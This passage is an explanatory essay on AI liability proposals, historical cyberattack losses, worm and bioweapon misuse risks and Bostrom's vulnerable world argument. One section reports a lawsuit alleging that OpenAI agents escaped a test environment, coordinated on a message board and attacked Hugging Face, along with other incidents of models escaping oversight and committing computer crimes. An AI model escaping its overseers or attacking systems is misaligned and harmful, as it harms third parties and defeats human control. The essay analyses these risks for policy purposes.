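Some plaintiffs are already trying to hold developers responsible for users' crimes. The Florida Attorney General has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that they sold a product that facilitates violence and assured users it was safe. In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan has proposed a "CLAIM Act" that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The European Union withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025,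 but *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for one after incidents involving AI agents.

### The SAFE AI Act

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) judge the SAFE AI Act to be the strongest of three American bills on advanced AI. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

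As described, that liability rule covers cases where a model does something nobody asked for. A ransomware gang that directs a model to attack a hospital intends the result, so it is unclear whether the rule would apply. The safety standards and the power to block releases are more relevant here, because they could limit what a hosted model will do for a criminal.

On 4 December 2026, the Act was still a discussion draft. Its only Republican backer was Celeste Maloy of Utah, who is sponsoring it with Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs. When they published an outline on 19 November, Jacobs said, "No industry gets to police itself" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The outline includes civil penalties for violations and lets states adopt stricter rules. A Senate draft reported in September would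 have given AI companies a duty of care but overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt dangerous models, but most of the Act would take effect only after 18 months. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind the best commercial ones, criminals could by then have free models better than any sold today.

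Much of the pressure for such laws comes from incidents that involved no human criminal. In September 2026, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined Consumer Reports and other organisations in asking the Senate for binding safety standards and compulsory independent audits (ARI, 2026). Their letter cited that summer's incidents, in which AI models had escaped human oversight and committed computer crimes.

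### An attack with no criminal to deter

The most serious of these incidents was an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over it. Bonta alleges that in July OpenAI's agents escaped from the company's test environment. About 1,200 agents took part in a shared message board, and about 700 then attacked Hugging Face. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), they took roughly 17,600 hostile actions over two and a half days, which is nearly 300 an hour.

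Nobody at OpenAI is accused of wanting the attack, so this was not misuse. Computer crime law also fits the case poorly, because Robert Morris's conviction for his worm depended on his having intended the unauthorised access, and no person appears to have intended it here. Neither the threat of prison nor a shortage of willing attackers could have prevented the attack.

California is instead suing OpenAI under its laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Attorney General Bonta rejects talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). He also alleges that OpenAI did not do the continuous monitoring its own safety policy required. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*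 (2026), he argues that the public should not have to pay for protection from OpenAI's experiments. This argument directly opposes relying on resilience, which leaves Hugging Face and everyone else to pay for their own defences.

OpenAI had not publicly answered the allegations when Johnson's article appeared on the day of the filing, and no court has ruled on them.

The state wants an injunction, the surrender of profits and a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The penalties would total $88 million if the court counted each of the 17,600 actions as a violation, but $400,000 if it counted only the 80 or so times OpenAI allegedly told the state it had lost control of its agents. Even the larger sum is less than 1% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue of roughly $13 billion, so an injunction that restricts testing could matter more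 to the company.

A developer should still be easier to deter than a ransomware gang, because it has a known address, money to lose and staff who assess legal risk. But the authorities have to learn about an incident before they can punish it, and the company holds much of the evidence. Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September and says the company replied with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Fifteen states had also demanded answers about the breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. A company penalised for each incident it admits has a reason to admit fewer, unless the law punishes concealment more heavily than the incident itself.

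## Does the record of hacking tell us how bad an attack could become?

Police and AI companies will always miss some attackers, so it matters how much harm one of them can do. John Halstead finds the record reassuring. He told Transformer in 2025 that the usual damage "just doesn't seem all that big in the grand scheme of things", since even NotPetya cost only about $10 billion. If decades of hacking have produced nothing worse, society can tolerate missing some attackers.

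Tom Johansmeyer, who used to run a service that estimates insurers' losses from catastrophes, reaches a similar conclusion with different figures. His *Surprising stats the worst economic losses from cyber catastrophes* lists 21 attacks since 1998 that hit many companies and cost at least $800 million each in 2023 dollars. Together they cost about $310 billion, and 93% of the losses occurred from 1998 to 2008. NotPetya cost less than the average attack on the list, while two email worms, SoBig in 2003 and MyDoom in 2004, cost more than $65 billion each.

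Johansmeyer acknowledges that the older figures are unreliable, because many come from news sites and company blogs that give no method. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, note that estimates of SoBig's cost ranged from $500 million to $30 billion at a single congressional hearing. They have more confidence in the NotPetya figure, which is based on a study that added $1.8 billion in losses at eight companies to $7.3 billion in lost revenue among firms further down their supply chains.

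### Why a moderate record says little about extremes

Even if the figures were perfect, the record would be too short to rule out a rare catastrophe. If a catastrophic attack had a 3% chance of happening each year, the chance of none in the 28 years from 1998 to 2026 would be 0.97²⁸, or 43%. With a 10% annual chance, the chance of none would be 5%. So the record is good evidence against a high annual risk, but it cannot distinguish a 3% risk from one close to zero.

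Cyber losses also vary enormously in size. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, examined how many people's personal records each data breach exposed. They found that for large breaches

chance of exposing at least *V* records ∝ 1 ÷ *V*^0.7

with a margin of 0.1 either way on the exponent. A breach ten times as large is therefore only about five times as rare. The table starts from an invented 1,000 breaches and compares this result with an exponent of 2, which would make extremes much rarer.

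| Records exposed | Breaches at least this large, exponent 0.7 | Breaches at least this large, exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 200 | 10 |
| 1 million | 40 | 0.1 |
| 10 million | 8 | 0.001 |

With an exponent of 0.7, a few giant breaches account for most of the records exposed. When the exponent is 1 or less, the distribution has an infinite average. In practice, the average of past breaches keeps rising as larger ones occur, so it is a poor guide to the future. Total losses also accelerate over time. By Maillart and Sornette's formula, doubling the length of the period multiplies total losses by about 2.7.

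Financial losses follow a similar pattern. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) analysed losses from 2008 to 2020 and found that most followed distributions with an infinite mean, whatever the business sector. Recent thefts show how quickly a record can go out of date. In February 2025 North Korean hackers stole $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, according to CSIS's *Who Pays?*. The $6.3 billion theft from Binance that Matthews reported in October 2026 was more than four times as large.

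These curves describe losses of the sizes that researchers have seen. Extending them to a catastrophe assumes that larger attacks face no new obstacles, but some do. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a report from GovAI, Halstead's research centre, estimates that a grid attack would have to cut power to about 100 million people for a week to do $100 billion of damage. That is roughly 10,000 times the disruption of any grid attack so far. The attackers would need to coordinate operations against dozens or hundreds of targets, so no single technical breakthrough would make such an attack easy.

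### How much worse the 2017 worms could have been

A worm is easier to scale up than a grid attack because it spreads by itself. WannaCry infected about 230,000 computers in seven hours, with the total doubling roughly every 1.2 hours, before Marcus Hutchins triggered its kill switch. In Halstead and Righetti's simplest model, four more hours at that pace would have led to about two million infections and $21 billion of damage. NotPetya spread only within the networks it entered, which limited most of the harm to organisations with links to Ukraine.

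Halstead and Righetti estimate that worst-case versions of the two worms could have done about $100 billion of damage in 2017. Their methods produce estimates from $6 billion to more than $3 trillion. They reject the highest because companies would have disconnected their computers as the news spread, and because a company that has already stopped work loses little more when the rest of its machines fail. Security has improved since 2017, but the difference between $10 billion and $100 billion depended largely on the attackers' choices and mistakes, which the next attacker may not repeat.

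In the same report, Halstead and Righetti asked security experts and successful forecasters what would happen if AI allowed a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to write exploits as powerful as EternalBlue within three months. Respondents were to assume that anyone could download the model and that it had no safeguards. In this scenario, the median estimate of the chance of a worm doing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected damage for the year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. No more than 21 people answered, so these numbers are rough. They are compatible with Halstead's earlier remark, since past damage was low partly because few people could write such exploits.

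### Why victims could recover

Most victims of hacking got back to work because they could replace the damaged data and machines. Boston Scientific, a maker of medical devices, had to shut down plants and distribution centres after an attack in 2026. By September it had fully restored its operations, though its chief executive said it had probably lost orders (Zipp, 2026, *Boston Scientific fully restores operations after cyberattack*). Backups make such recoveries possible. While the computers are down, staff can often do essential work by hand, as pilots and controllers did when Britain's air traffic system failed.

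Criminals' interests also limited the damage. A ransomware gang needs a victim who still has money and believes that paying will help, so destroying a company earns the gang nothing. Gangs also try not to attract too much attention. In 2008 a Ukrainian group released Conficker, a worm that infected about ten million computers. Halstead and Righetti report that the group never used the worm for a major attack because it feared prosecution.

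An attacker who wants to destroy has no reason to leave the victim able to pay. Backups still help, but only if the attacker cannot reach them, and a worm with full control of a computer can delete any backups connected to it. A Ukrainian official said that NotPetya wiped a tenth of the country's computers and that half of those were beyond recovery.

Manual control is also a vulnerable backup, because staff must first notice that something is wrong. *UK power facility disabled for days after suspected state-linked cyberattack* (Jones, 2026) reports that hackers linked to Iran shut down a small British power facility for four days in July 2026. The attack affected only that facility. In December 2026 The Hacker News described a wider campaign against American and British industrial systems, which had moved from one manufacturer's equipment to several. In some of these attacks, the hackers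 altered the safety programming of industrial controllers and weakened alarms, according to YAC News' *Iran-linked hackers target U.S. water and UK energy infrastructure* (2026). Weaker alarms make it harder for operators to notice a fault and take over by hand.

Punishment may not deter such people either. State hackers are safe from prosecution at home, and someone who expects to die in an attack has no reason to fear prison. Jailing them can still prevent an attack, but only if the police find them before they act.

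### When a single success could kill many people

Biological weapons are the usual example of misuse in which one success could be catastrophic. The deaths could not be reversed the way a company restores its files from a backup. Society would also lose the chance to learn from smaller disasters, as Microsoft did when it introduced regular security updates in 2003 because of the survivable worms of the preceding years. Carissa Véliz told Transformer that with AI "we can't just wait for it to go wrong and then correct it".

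The best evidence about people who wanted to cause mass death and had the money to pursue it comes from Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to hasten the apocalypse. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011) draws on interviews with former leaders about the cult's weapons programmes, and Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* summarises the findings. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology, yet its attempted biological attacks between 1990 and 1993 appear to have harmed nobody. The cult then turned to nerve gas and killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

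Motive, money and a scientific education were therefore not enough. Bleek emphasises that the cult lacked the practical knowledge that comes from laboratory work, but he also blames its bungling, which a future group might avoid. An AI system could correct some of a group's mistakes, though novices who answered biology questions better with AI may not do better in a laboratory.

Fear of the police delayed even Aum by about two years. In 1990 officers arrested three of its leaders over a land purchase. The police did not know about the weapons, but the cult expected a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. It resumed the biological programme in 1992. The police missed a chance to stop the cult for good in 1993, when neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of its buildings. Officers took samples but did not have them tested until after the subway attack.

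According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), several senior American politicians and academics predicted after the subway attack that terrorists would use such weapons to cause mass casualties within five or ten years. This did not happen, which is some evidence that such attacks were hard, but would-be attackers could not ask an AI system for help at the time.

### Bostrom's argument

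In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He thinks people would have destroyed many cities. Among billions of people, a few will want to do almost any given thing, whether from hatred, delusion or curiosity. Bostrom calls those who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". They cannot do so today because they lack the means.

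A weapon does not have to be easy to make to threaten civilisation if it is powerful enough. Bostrom imagines one that five semi-skilled people could make in a year. If it were a small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If it were a disease that could kill billions after a single release, he expects that some group would destroy civilisation within a few years. He regards it as an open question whether such a technology exists.

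In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson writes that he has yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming more destructive, through hacking or any other means. He also warns against basing policy on extreme and very unlikely cases.

The history of worms partly supports both Bostrom and Hanson. Halstead and Righetti count between four and nine worms that low-skilled attackers released from 1998 to 2005 with destructive motives. When worms were easy to write, somebody was willing to release one about once a year, as Bostrom would expect. Better email filters and automatic updates then made worms harder to write, and lone hackers stopped causing major outbreaks for more than a decade, which is the opposite of the trend Hanson doubts. But only four of the 17 major worms since 1998 damaged data, two of those four came from governments,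 and people willing to crash strangers' computers may not be willing to kill anyone.

### An example with 120 willing people

Invented numbers show how a tiny share of users could matter. Suppose an AI service has 1.2 billion users and one in ten million would try to kill a large number of people with its help. That is 120 people. If each has a 1% chance of success, and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

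1 − (1 − 0.01)¹²⁰ ≈ 70%

| Share of users who try | Number of people | Chance that each succeeds | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 120 | 1% | 70% |
| 1 in 100 million | 12 | 1% | 11% |
| 1 in 10 million | 120 | 0.1% | 11% |
| 1 in 100 million | 12 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

Making either rate ten times lower cuts the chance of a disaster from 70% to 11%. Deterring nine in ten of these people would therefore reduce the risk about as much as making the task ten times harder.

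A measure that works well against ordinary crime may not be enough here. Deterring half of all ransomware attackers would prevent roughly half of the harm, but if the law deterred half of these 120 people, the chance of at least one success would still be 45%. Bringing it below 1% would require cutting the number of people, or each person's chance of success, by a factor of about 120.

The result also assumes that each person's chance of success is independent of the others'. Aum's repeated attempts seem to have failed for similar reasons, and 120 people using the same AI system might all run into the same obstacle. In the extreme case, there is a 1% chance that the system's help is good enough for everyone and a 99% chance that it is good enough for nobody. The chance of at least one success is then 1%, however many people try.

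Nobody has measured the share of users who would attempt mass murder. Police records include only people who were caught or who attacked, and people with such plans are unlikely to admit them in a survey. Nobody has measured their chance of success either, because experiments can test parts of the task but not a real attack. Nobody knows how many of them the police or an AI company would stop in time.

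Even for computer worms, which have a history, informed people disagree widely about how willing hackers would be to do damage. Halstead and Righetti asked how likely it was that, within a year, at least one team of ten experienced hackers would be willing to release a data-damaging worm if it could. Their own estimate was 4%. The median was 60% among the four experts who answered and 90% among the 13 forecasters.
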